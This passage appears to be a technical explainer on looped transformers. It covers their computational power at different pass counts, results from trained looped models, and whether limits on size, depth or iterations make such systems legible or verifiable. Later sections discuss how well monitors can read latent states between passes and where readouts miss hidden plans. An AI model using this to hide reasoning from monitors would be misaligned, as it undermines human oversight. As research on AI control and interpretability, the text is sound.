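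If memory stays polynomial but the number of passes is unlimited, the transformer can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class that allows polynomial memory and any amount of time. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A program can try every line of play while storing only the current one, so it needs little memory but may need exponentially many steps.

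Zhang (2026) proves in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* that such a loop can't do more than this, because a computer can simulate it by storing the state and a small counter for the passes.

Zhang mainly studies loops that carry a small state instead of a column for every token. The block can reread the input in each pass, but can write only to a few slots. Zhang shows that if the total size of the slots grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, the loop has too little memory to evaluate circuits in general, even with polynomially many passes. This result assumes that some problems in P need more than polylogarithmic memory.

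For loops with a full state, polynomial padding and growing precision, the classes are as follows.

| Passes for an input of length $n$ | Problems the loop can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fixed number | TC⁰ | parity, multiplication |
| order $\log n$ | TC¹ | connectivity in a graph |
| order $\log^d n$ | TC^d | evaluating threshold circuits of depth $\log^d n$ |
| any fixed power of $\log n$ | NC | solving linear equations |
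| polynomial | P | evaluating any circuit |
| no limit | PSPACE | deciding who wins at Hex |

### Which differences are proved

Each row of the table contains the one above it, but nobody has proved that any row is strictly larger than the one above. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question. If the two were equal, a fixed number of passes with enough padding could solve every problem in P. Most researchers think this very unlikely, since decades of work have produced no fast parallel method for problems such as circuit evaluation. But claims that a looped transformer needs more than a fixed number of passes for connectivity, or that it can't evaluate circuits in $\log^d n$ passes, depend on conjectures such as TC⁰ differing from NC or NC from P.

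Two of the differences have been proved. AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit family can compute parity. NC is smaller than PSPACE, because every problem in NC can be solved with memory bounded by some power of $\log n$, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that polynomial memory can solve more problems. So removing the limit on passes adds power, although nobody knows at which row of the table the power first increases.

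Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a bound that doesn't rely on any conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups, in which the answer to one becomes the question for the next, and their transformers have columns that can attend only to earlier ones. For a chain of $L$ lookups, a transformer with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of $n$, and the task is exponentially easier with $L + 1$ layers. The bound also covers loops with $L$ applied layers. But it depends on the direction of attention, since Chen and colleagues also give a task that is hard for these transformers but solvable by a far shallower one whose columns can attend both ways.

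### Why the theory doesn't supply a number

These classes describe how the number of passes has to grow as inputs get longer, so they don't distinguish between loop counts at a single input length. For $n = 1{,}024$, $\log_2 n$ is 10, its square is 100 and its cube is 1,000, which is almost $n$. A limit of 1,000 passes at this length could therefore come from a constant, a power of the logarithm or a polynomial in $n$, which fall in three different rows. The classes also ignore constant factors, so "order $\log n$" covers $1{,}000 \log_2 n$ passes as well as $\log_2 n$.

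Any real model has a longest input it can take, so a limit on passes that looks strict in theory may not restrict it. For example, a fixed limit of 31 passes keeps the path-doubling transformer within TC⁰ because it fails on large enough graphs, but those graphs have more than two billion nodes.

The theorems are also about models that answer every input exactly, and a model that is right on most inputs may need fewer passes. They show that suitable weights exist, but Svete and colleagues make no claim about whether training finds them. The classes also don't rank problems by how much harm a solution could do. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that width may matter more than depth for tasks that depend on knowledge, so a dangerous task of that kind might need very few passes. The theory therefore gives no threshold between safe and unsafe loop counts, and practical criteria for a limit have to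 come from elsewhere.

It is more useful for predicting how changing the number of passes would affect a particular algorithm. Cutting the passes from ten to five halves the number of instructions a SUBLEQ machine can run, but reduces the longest path that path doubling can find from 1,024 edges to 32.

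## What trained looped models do with extra passes

The constructions prove that a looped transformer with the right weights can run any program, but not that training on data will find weights that make good use of the loop. For language models, the evidence is fairly positive that trained models use their loops well, at least for small loop counts, but mostly negative on whether they keep improving when run for more passes than in training.

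### Huginn and its 32 passes

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight stored layers. Two layers run once to turn the text into vectors, four form the looped block, and two run once at the end to predict the next token. With 32 passes through the block, the model applies $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

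The state starts as random numbers, and each pass $i$ computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

where $R$ is the block, $s_{i-1}$ is the state from the last pass, and $e$ is the output of the first two layers. Supplying $e$ again on every pass is called input injection, and it means that the block can always reread the text. Training used a random number of passes for each batch, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many loop counts.

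On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn scored 0 per cent with one pass and 42 per cent with 32 (35 per cent under stricter marking), writing out its reasoning in both cases. A version with averaged weights from late in training reached 47 per cent with 64 passes. The averaging may explain the gain, and 64 passes was within the range Huginn had seen in training, so this isn't evidence that running longer than in training helps. About one training batch in twenty used more than 64 passes, according to the formula that Geiping and colleagues give for choosing the number.

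How many passes are useful depends on the task. On a set of hard science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes if the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example in the prompt, it improved up to about 20 passes, and with 25 to 50 examples, it improved up to about 32. So the model uses extra passes to take in more information.

Training can fail to produce a model that benefits from extra passes, even when a proof shows that suitable weights exist. In the first attempt to train Huginn, the repeated passes mixed the positions together until they all held the same vector. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so its predictions were no better with 32 passes than with one. Geiping and colleagues solved this by changing the normalising steps in each layer and lowering the learning rate.

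### Ouro and its four passes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each pass runs through all the layers. Training began with eight passes, but the loss (prediction error) kept spiking, so the team cut the number to four. They suspect that small disturbances grow when the training signal travels back through the same layers many times.

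A user can run Ouro for longer. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and on two sets of competition problems. The reasoning model is a version of Ouro with further training on worked solutions.

| Passes | 1.4B base model, MMLU | 2.6B reasoning model, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
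| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 (as trained) | 67.5 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the second pass, and scores fall after the fourth. They fall much further on the competition problems, probably because writing a long solution gives the model more chances to go wrong. The 1.4B reasoning model does slightly better with five passes than with four, but then declines too. The one exception to the decline that Zhu and colleagues report is that the models' responses to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four passes.

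They also tested what looping improves. In one experiment, small models memorised invented biographies. They stored about two bits per parameter whether or not they were looped, so extra passes didn't let them hold more facts. In another, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, such as $(a \times b) + c$, modulo 23 without writing any intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model got 35 per cent right, while a 3-layer block that ran four times got 92 per cent. Both apply 12 layers, but the looped model stores the weights for only three. A 3-layer model without looping got 11 per cent.

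So training can find weights that use the loop well, at least when a task repeats the same kind of step. Every model had the same training budget, and the 12-layer model might catch up with more training. The arrangement of the loop also matters, since a 6-layer block that ran twice got only 35 per cent.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar benefit on problems that require chaining facts. Models trained with more passes generally learned longer chains. Varying the number of passes during training worked better than fixing it, and one model trained this way scored over 90 per cent on chains of 20 to 22 steps.

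### Models that get worse with a third loop

Ouro may decline after four passes only because it was never trained with more. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a separate model for each loop count. Its four coding models each have seven billion parameters, were trained on 18 trillion tokens, and ran for the same number of loops in testing as in training.

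| Loops | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 34.3 |

A second loop improved results a great deal, but a third made them worse than with a single loop. This pattern didn't hold on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, where the four-loop model did best of the four.

Unlike ordinary looped models, these run several loops at once to save time. To allow this, each token uses the preceding token's state from the previous loop instead of its own. Yang and colleagues partly blame this mismatch for the collapse after two loops. They find that the mismatch stays about the same size from loop to loop, while the useful change to the prediction shrinks after the second. They calculate that the mismatch is 30 to 45 times the gain, but this ratio means little because the mismatch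 is a distance between vectors and the gain is a difference between probability distributions. They also didn't train an ordinary sequential loop for comparison. Ouro, which loops sequentially, improved up to four passes, so the collapse may be specific to the parallel design.

Ordinary loops also show diminishing returns. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares small models by their loss, where lower is better. A plain 6-layer model reached 2.951 and a plain 12-layer model reached 2.818. The best looped model ran a 6-layer block three times and reached 2.909. It applied 18 layers in total but closed only about a third of the gap between the two plain models.

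Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that a block run $r$ times is equivalent to about $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks, so four passes are equivalent to 1.9 blocks and 32 passes to 4.9. They also cite another team's study in which performance peaked at an intermediate loop count and then collapsed.

### Two passes in released products

Released looped models have used few passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. That model has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice.

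Z.ai adapted its existing model GLM-5 to the loop. According to a report on GLM-5.4 by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), the company found that models trained with a loop from the start did worse than ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation. In the company's test on a 30-billion-parameter model, adapting the model later noticeably improved it and raised the total cost of training by about 10 per cent.

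Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters. When it announced the model, the company had not released independent results, full benchmark tables or the weights, so we can't yet tell from the claim how much the second pass contributes. Z.ai acknowledges that the model sometimes spends too long reasoning and checking its own work, which may offset some of the benefit.

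### States that stop changing

The state of many trained loops settles down after a while. If $F$ is one pass on a given input, then a state $z^*$ is a fixed point when

$$F(z^*) = z^*$$

Another pass from $z^*$ gives $z^*$ again, and so do a thousand more, so the answer can no longer change.

A trained model usually approaches a fixed point without reaching it, but further passes still end up changing very little. Suppose each pass moves the state half as far as the one before. After any pass, all the remaining passes together can move the state no further than that pass did, and after 20 passes the steps are about a millionth of their original size. Raising the loop count from 50 to 5,000 would then use a hundred times as much computation in the loop and give practically the same result.

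In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 passes on maths problems and measured how quickly each state approached its final value. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model adapted to loop all settled quickly, while the 1.4B Ouro model kept drifting. In the models that settled, the state still changed from layer to layer within the looped block, but it went through the same cycle on every pass. The attention patterns repeated too, so a late pass in these models performs nearly the same operations on nearly the same numbers as the one before.

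Input injection helps to explain why. For some of these models, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

where $e$ is the injected input and $\mathcal{R}$ is everything nonlinear. Without injection, $A$ just copies the old state, so nothing in this linear part fades. With injection, training can choose an $A$ that shrinks it. In three adapted models, the long-run shrinkage factor was between 0.45 and 0.52 per pass. At 0.5, only about 0.1 per cent of the old state would survive ten passes by this route. This is only a partial explanation, because the nonlinear part can also preserve or amplify information.

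Some tokens settle in fewer passes than others, and a few don't settle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once its state changes by less than 2 per cent on every later pass. Some tokens settled before earlier ones in the same text, and a token's place in the text had little to do with how many passes it needed. Geiping and colleagues found a few tokens whose states circled instead of settling, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. Other tokens' states drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers suggest the model could use this drift to count its passes, but they didn't test the idea. Blayney and colleagues found that such exceptions are rare.

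Continued changes to a model's state don't necessarily improve its answers. Ouro's state keeps drifting, but its scores fall after four or five passes. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, models trained with a fixed number of passes slowly converged towards states that their output layer had not been trained to decode. Earlier recurrent networks had a similar problem. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) recounts how networks trained on small puzzles in 2021 solved larger ones by running longer, and how a 2022 study found that too many iterations could spoil the answer. The 2022 study called this "overthinking" and prevented it with input injection and a different training method.

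### Settling compared with running a program

Reaching a fixed point is harmless if the computation is finished. The path-doubling transformer in the previous section reaches one when its table contains every connection in the graph. The SUBLEQ machine reaches one too, since its programs end with an instruction that changes nothing.

What a loop can compute depends on how much it does before it settles. The SUBLEQ program for $6 \times 700$ takes 1,401 passes, and its state must be different after each one, because if a state repeated, the program would never finish. A block that settled after 30 passes on every input could run only the first 30 instructions of such a program.

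The machine also has to keep different states apart. Multiplying by 700 and multiplying by 7 differ only in the starting value of a counter, so a block that drew all its states towards one point would lose that difference. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's state follows similar paths from different random starting points. This makes its answers more reliable, and they can still depend on the question because the model receives the text again on every pass. But when a number exists only in the state, such as a running total, the block has to keep its different values distinguishable.

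The SUBLEQ block's rounding layer provides this protection. It removes small errors without pulling the whole state towards a single point, so the machine can be stable and still change on every pass.

### Training a loop to keep going

A network can learn something similar if its training demands it. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, trained small looped transformers on Rule 30, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. A cell's new value is 1 if its left neighbour differs from the result of an OR between the cell and its right neighbour:

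$$x_i \leftarrow x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \lor x_{i+1})$$

Each pass of the block had to carry out one Rule 30 update of a 64-cell row. Rule 30 is chaotic, so a single wrong cell soon makes much of the row wrong. The models were trained on 1 to 12 passes and were given only the correct final row, not the rows in between. Kavuncu and Hafez then ran them for more passes. On this task, a model whose state settles has failed, because the row should keep changing.

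An ordinary looped transformer with about 49,000 parameters learned the first 12 updates but became inaccurate soon afterwards. Across five training runs, it continued to get all 64 cells right in at least 95 per cent of rows for 18 to 31 passes. By pass 60 it got no rows entirely right.

One small change fixed this. The ordinary block adds its update $\Delta(x)$ to a full copy of the old state. Kavuncu and Hafez kept only 90 per cent of the old state instead:

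$$x \leftarrow 0.9\,x + \Delta(x)$$

With this change, the model got 99.6 per cent of rows right at pass 60. An old error now shrinks by a tenth on each pass unless the block renews it, so it halves in six or seven passes. In the ordinary model, halving a small error took 39. Six designs with some form of decay all succeeded at 60 passes, in all 30 training runs. In 29 of those runs, the model still got more than half the rows right after 1,000 passes, over 80 times as many as in training. (A seventh design, which combined the fixed decay with a learned gate, succeeded in only two runs out of five.)

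One of the six successful designs came from earlier work on models meant to settle at a fixed point. Trained on Rule 30, it updated the row correctly through pass 60 in every run and corrected small errors faster than any other design. The tendency to settle therefore depends on what training rewards as well as on the architecture.

Decay makes it harder to retain information, however, and a computer needs memory cells that keep their contents while other parts of the state change. A separate test measured how well the models could recall earlier rows after running for up to 20 passes. The ordinary model recalled 54 per cent of the rows exactly, and models with a fixed decay did no better. A model with a learned gate, which controls the size of each update based on the current contents, recalled 71 per cent. LSTM-UT, which adds a separate gated memory to the block, recalled 68 per cent and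 was the only design among the best on both tests.

These models are tiny, and Rule 30 defines exactly what one pass should do. The trained SUBLEQ computer described earlier had a similar advantage, since it learned from single instructions. Ordinary text has no labels that match the steps of a calculation to passes. Kavuncu and Hafez also tried LSTM-UT on ordinary text, where it was competitive with another looped design, but that comparison doesn't show that LSTM-UT learned to run long programs.

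A cap of four passes would leave Ouro, GLM-5.4 and Nanbeige4.2-3B running as their developers intended, and allowing more passes would probably not make them much more capable. Huginn would lose most of its ability under that cap, but it is an experimental model and gains little beyond a few dozen passes on the tasks tested. Developers also have practical reasons to use few passes, since each sequential pass takes time and training becomes less stable as the number of passes grows.

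But these low counts reflect how developers train language models today, not an upper bound on what looped transformers can do. In the Rule 30 results, a different training task and a one-number change to the update extended the useful range from about 20 passes to hundreds. If developers found a comparable method for language models, a cap of four passes would start to restrict what the models can do, and a cap of 1,000 might allow far more computation than it does now.

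## Whether capped size and depth make a looped system readable

Limits on parameters and stored layers appeal to people who want legible systems, meaning systems whose internals let a person work out what they compute and what they will do. For looped transformers, there is a four-step argument against relying on such limits:

1. Simple parts, few parameters and few stored layers are meant to keep a system legible.
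2. A block within those limits can run any program if nothing limits its passes.
3. For some programs, nobody can foresee the behaviour from the text.
4. So the limits alone do not guarantee that a system is legible.

The conclusion is modest. A particular looped transformer may still be easy to read, but its small size doesn't ensure this.

### What small size does for a reader

Small size helps with one kind of reading, which is tracing what each weight does and how the state changes. Every weight in the nine-layer block that Giannou and colleagues designed has a known purpose, and Loom needs only about 8,000 nonzero weights, so a patient reader could learn what all of them do. The state is just as clear, because each memory column holds an ordinary binary integer between passes. The reader can therefore follow every step as the machine computes 3 + 4 or 6 × 700.

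Those weights are easy to explain because people chose them, but a trained block of the same size has no such explanation. We also can't infer much about how much a system computes from its size. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) points out that computing in activations makes the amount of inference "separable from parameter count".

The constructions in earlier sections establish step 2, provided that memory can grow with the number of passes. It doesn't matter here whether ordinary training ever produces such a machine, because a guarantee has to cover everything a limit allows, including hand-built machines.

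### The halting problem on the SUBLEQ machine

A SUBLEQ program finishes when the program counter reaches the end instruction. Turing's argument shows that nobody can write a program that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether that program will finish.

Suppose such a checker exists. A programmer can then build a program, D, around it. D takes the text of a program, stored as numbers in memory, and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D enters a pair of instructions that jump to each other forever, and if the answer is no, D goes to the end instruction.

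When D is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker answers that it will finish, and finishes if the checker answers that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker is always right. Writing the checker in another language wouldn't help, because the SUBLEQ machine can run a translation of any program.

D is artificial, but short, ordinary programs can also be hard to predict. One example starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the program takes 111 rounds and reaches 9,232 along the way. Every starting number tried so far has reached 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do, so someone who understands every weight in the block and every line of this program still can't say whether it always finishes.

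Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result from whether a program finishes to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose, for instance, that a checker could tell whether a program will finish with 7 in column 5. For any program P and input, a user could write a longer program that runs P on that input and then puts 7 in column 5. The longer program finishes with 7 there exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other output.

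These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to predict. The text of the multiplication program shows that it takes $1 + 2y$ passes. A cautious checker can also approve only the programs it can prove acceptable, though it will reject some harmless ones. For example, if it required every loop to run a preset number of times, every approved program would finish. But this restricts the program, which these designs keep in the state, so no limit on the block's weights or layers imposes it.

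The theorems also assume unlimited memory. If the state is finite, the question can be answered in principle, but answering it can take an impractical number of passes.

### What a limit of T passes changes

If the machine always stops after $T$ passes, the question of whether a given input leads to a given output becomes decidable. A user can run the block $T$ times and check the output, or unroll the loop by writing out the block $T$ times as an ordinary stack of $9T$ layers.

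A limit still doesn't give us a general way to know the answer sooner. Suppose a checker could always tell, in at most $T/2$ passes, whether a program will finish within $T$. A version of D that used this checker could get its answer with passes left and then do the opposite, which would lead to the same contradiction. So for some programs, we can't learn the result much faster than by running them.

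How useful the limit is depends on its size. At Loom's speed of about 10 milliseconds per pass, 32 passes take a third of a second, but a trillion passes take more than 300 years.

Each run also tests only one input, while many safety claims are about every possible input, such as the claim that no prompt will make a model reveal a password. Even a program that takes only two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs. Trying them all at a million runs per second would take about 585,000 years.

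Understanding the program may not help us find the inputs that trigger a particular behavior either. For example, a program could multiply two whole numbers greater than 1 and set a flag if the product equals a certain 2,048-bit number $N$. Its text makes clear what it does, and long multiplication keeps the number of passes manageable. But finding an input that sets the flag means factoring $N$, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody being able to do that for a well-chosen $N$.

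### Proving something about every input

Researchers usually study this as a reachability problem, which asks whether any input in an allowed set can lead to an output in a given set. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, including many for which no one has found a fast method in decades of trying. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose own proposed solutions are quick to check.

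Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove similar results for loops. Their block has no attention, and none of its layers is more than four neurons wide. The difficulty of reachability depends on the limit on passes:

| Limit on passes | Difficulty of reachability |
|---|---|
| $T$, written as $T$ tally marks | NP-complete |
| $T$, written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
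| none | undecidable |

How $T$ is written matters because theorists measure a method's running time against the length of the problem's description. A million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits, so when $T$ is in binary, even a single run is exponentially long relative to the description. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no fast general method. With no limit on passes, the problem is undecidable even for a single, fully known starting point.

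The state in this construction is four numbers between 0 and 1. Two of them hold the tape on either side of a Turing machine's head, written in base 4 with each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. For example, the tape 1011 becomes 0.3133 in base 4, or about 0.871 in decimal. One of the two tape numbers also records the machine's current condition, and the third number is working space.

The fourth number is a flag that rises above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit (a 0 or a 2) and never goes back down. It is needed because a verifier has to consider whole ranges of starting values, and most values in a range contain an invalid digit somewhere, so they don't represent any tape. Without the flag, one of these values might reach the target by accident and produce a false yes.

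Bournez and colleagues also consider the reverse question, whether every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. Complete verification tools are designed to answer this question. Even for a single pass through a network four neurons wide, it is coNP-complete, or as hard as showing that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. Allowing some tolerance in the answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

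These results all concern the worst case, and the construction relies on numbers with unlimited digits. Moving the tape multiplies a number by four, so small differences between states grow quickly. Bournez and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that the two harder cases in the table would not arise for a block that never moves two states further apart. Many trained loops settle towards a fixed point, so they may be easier to verify than this construction.

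Attention can make a transformer hard to analyse even without a loop. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of a certain kind, whether any input makes it output 1. Their proof needs only four layers, each run once. The input is a pattern of tiles, which can encode the complete record of a program's run, and the transformer only checks that neighbouring tiles fit together. Deciding whether an acceptable record exists is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

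So limiting size and depth does not make questions about all inputs decidable, whether or not the network loops. Looping also makes questions about a single input harder, because a transformer that runs once produces its answer at the end of that run, but one that loops with no limit on its passes may never produce one.

Capping input length makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how the cap is written. Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes it decidable, but Sälzer and colleagues show that it remains NEXP-hard. They add that the same difficulty affects attempts to explain a model. For example, to find the smallest set of suspicious words that always makes a spam filter reject a message, someone has to check whether any message containing those words gets through. Their proofs use hard attention, and they don't know whether similar results hold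 for softmax.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) also study hard attention, and their results hold at fixed precision. They describe transformers whose size grows only as a power of $n$, but which reject every input shorter than $2^{2^n}$ tokens and accept some longer one. For $n = 6$, the shortest accepted input has at least $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ tokens, so testing would never find it. No real context window could hold it either, which limits the example's practical importance. They report that verification tools have made real progress on feed-forward networks but that transformers remain "largely out of reach".

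Loops sometimes make proofs easier. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every round of a loop. In the multiplication program, the running total $r$ and the counter $k$ satisfy

$$r = x\,(k + y - 1)$$

each time the program is about to add $x$. At the start $k$ is $1 - y$, so both sides are 0. Each round adds $x$ to $r$ and 1 to $k$, which raises both sides by $x$. The loop ends when $k$ reaches 1, and then $r = xy$. Checking one round proves that the program is correct for every $x$ and every positive $y$, as long as the numbers fit in memory, whether it takes 15 passes or 1,401.

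Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, apply this idea to recurrent networks. Their method automatically looks for invariants and uses them to reduce a question about a recurrent network to simpler questions about non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype performs orders of magnitude better than earlier methods. The method needs a suitable invariant, and Rice's theorem implies that no method can find one for every program.

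### Depth in disguise

Someone might object that looping is just another way to add depth, so a limit on depth should count every layer each time it runs.

This is right about how to count. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compare two looped models with an ordinary one:

| Model | Stored layers | Applied layers |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 16 passes | 8 | 68 |
| Ouro 2.6B, 4 passes | 48 | 192 |
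| Qwen3.6-27B, not looped | 64 | 64 |

Huginn has an eighth as many stored layers as the Qwen model but slightly more applied layers. A limit of 100 layers would allow all three models if it counted stored layers, but would exclude Ouro at its normal setting if it counted applied layers.

But a limit on applied layers is an iteration budget. For Huginn, a limit of 132 applied layers is the same as a limit of 32 passes. The user chooses the number of passes, so the model file alone doesn't determine how many layers Huginn applies. Accepting the objection therefore means giving up the idea that limits on the stored network are enough.

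The number of layers applied can also overstate the computation a prediction needs. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that four of Huginn's 32 passes were enough to reproduce 95.4 per cent of the full model's predictions.

In informal online comments about Astra, some commenters argued that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. One thought the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because shared weights restrict what it can compute. Another thought it would be harder, because a loop can learn some operations that a standard transformer can't. The commenters didn't test these opinions on matched models.

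### Readable programs on a universal machine

Whether a system is universal doesn't determine whether people can read it. The SUBLEQ machine can run the four-line multiplication program, and Loom can run a Snake game that a programmer wrote in C. Someone with the source code can read either program. Researchers still can't reliably read an ordinary language model's activations, even though the model applies a fixed number of layers for each token.

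This is compatible with the four-step argument, which is only about what the limits guarantee. But it rules out the stronger claim that a system must be unreadable because it can run any program. Nor does an iteration budget guarantee that a system is readable, since a network can be unreadable after a single pass.

Some trained recurrent models seem to use an algorithm that researchers can partly recover. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studies models that answer questions by following a chain of connections through a graph, working in activations instead of text. The experimenters changed the connections at a chosen distance along the chain and compared the model's states before and after the change. They also copied the state at a chosen step from one run into the other, to see whether the answer changed to match the run the state came from.

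If a model searches outward one connection at a time, changes close to its starting point should affect its state early, and more distant changes should affect it later. The Bottleneck-latent design mostly behaved this way, though a single step sometimes covered more than one connection. The evidence was less clear for the other recurrent design. So recurrence can produce a recognisable procedure, but doesn't always.

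### Reading the state between passes

Training a looped model with a varying number of passes, as was done with Huginn, favors intermediate states that can be decoded. If training sometimes stops the loop after 5 passes and sometimes after 50, the output layers have to be able to turn the state after pass 5 into a prediction.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to follow Huginn's answers as they developed. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, each with the answers in 25 random orders, and applied the output layers after each of 30 passes. They call this an exact readout because it is the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there.

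One question noted that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are. Huginn first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm", which is correct. Across the benchmark, 32 per cent of cases included a reversal, in which one answer led for at least three passes in a row before another took over for good. In 72 per cent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. (The paper compares this with 25 per cent for chance, but its categories cover only the three wrong options, so a third would be a fairer baseline.)

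The new answer was correct in only 52 per cent of reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 per cent higher in cases with a reversal, which would put the other cases at about 39 per cent if the difference is relative. They conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Huginn also took 54 per cent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract instead describes a 54 per cent reduction for the unrelated options, but the reduction would be about 35 per cent.)

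Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found less evidence of readable steps in the same model. They gave Huginn short sums and told it to answer without written working. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a step-by-step calculation should produce the 6 before the 7. In 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in its ranking of possible tokens, with no clear period in which the intermediate result came first. In most examples the two numbers swapped order around the sixth pass, which might be a sign of some revision, but Lu and colleagues left that for later work.

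They also found that readability depends on the layer and the decoding method. After the last layer of the block, Huginn's own output layers produced almost only numbers, while a simpler method applied to the same state produced words such as "unity" and "friendships". After the first layer, the simpler method produced the numbers and the output layers didn't.

The two studies are compatible, because Cui and Ye read the state only at the end of a pass and only with the output layers, the one place where training requires it to be decodable. They show that Huginn's preferred answer can change in a recognisable way, but the results from Lu and colleagues suggest that this doesn't amount to a readable calculation.

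Wang and Reid found a similar pattern in Ouro, which was trained to make a usable prediction at the end of every loop. A simple decoder applied at the end of a loop matched the model's final top choice up to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent one layer before the end of the last loop.

They also used a more elaborate tool, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes in the state at one layer affect a later layer and uses that estimate to translate the earlier state into words. Given a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens found "Italy" in Ouro's state, though the word wasn't in the prompt. The lens could map the idea forward within a loop but not from one loop into the next. Wang and Reid's explanation is that Ouro turns its conclusions into something close to a token at the end of each loop, and the next loop converts them back into its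 own internal form.

In Huginn, the lens could read only about two passes ahead. But Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses at different passes and found them almost identical, so a lens from one pass works at the others. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so a lens can't be reused this way.

A poor choice of lens can mislead the reader. When Wang and Reid aimed a single lens at Ouro's final layer, it showed only punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onward.

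Even a good readout after each pass shows only what the model would predict if it stopped there. The model could keep a running total or a plan in its state without changing that prediction. Training for variable loop counts doesn't require the total or plan to be readable.

One online commenter described an informal test of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, in which the output was the same after every loop for more than 95 per cent of tokens. The commenter suggested that a monitor could concentrate on the remaining tokens, where the extra loops change the output, but noted that many of the changes affected only the wording and that the cause of a change can't be read from the change itself. Another commenter, who had worked with Huginn, thought that reading the outputs after each loop would still be much worse for monitoring than reading a written chain of thought, because they are single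 tokens instead of a connected explanation.

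## Which loops a budget has to count, and in what unit

A looped transformer repeats its block before it produces a token, but an AI system can also loop by carrying hidden vectors from one token to the next, writing intermediate text and reading it back, or saving notes and opening them in a later session. With enough memory, any of these four loops can supply the unlimited iteration that universal computation needs. A limit on passes within a token restricts only the repetition of the block.

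### Where the repetition can happen

| Where the loop is | What each round hands to the next | What a simple cap would count |
|---|---|---|
| within one token | the state, a table of activations | passes per token |
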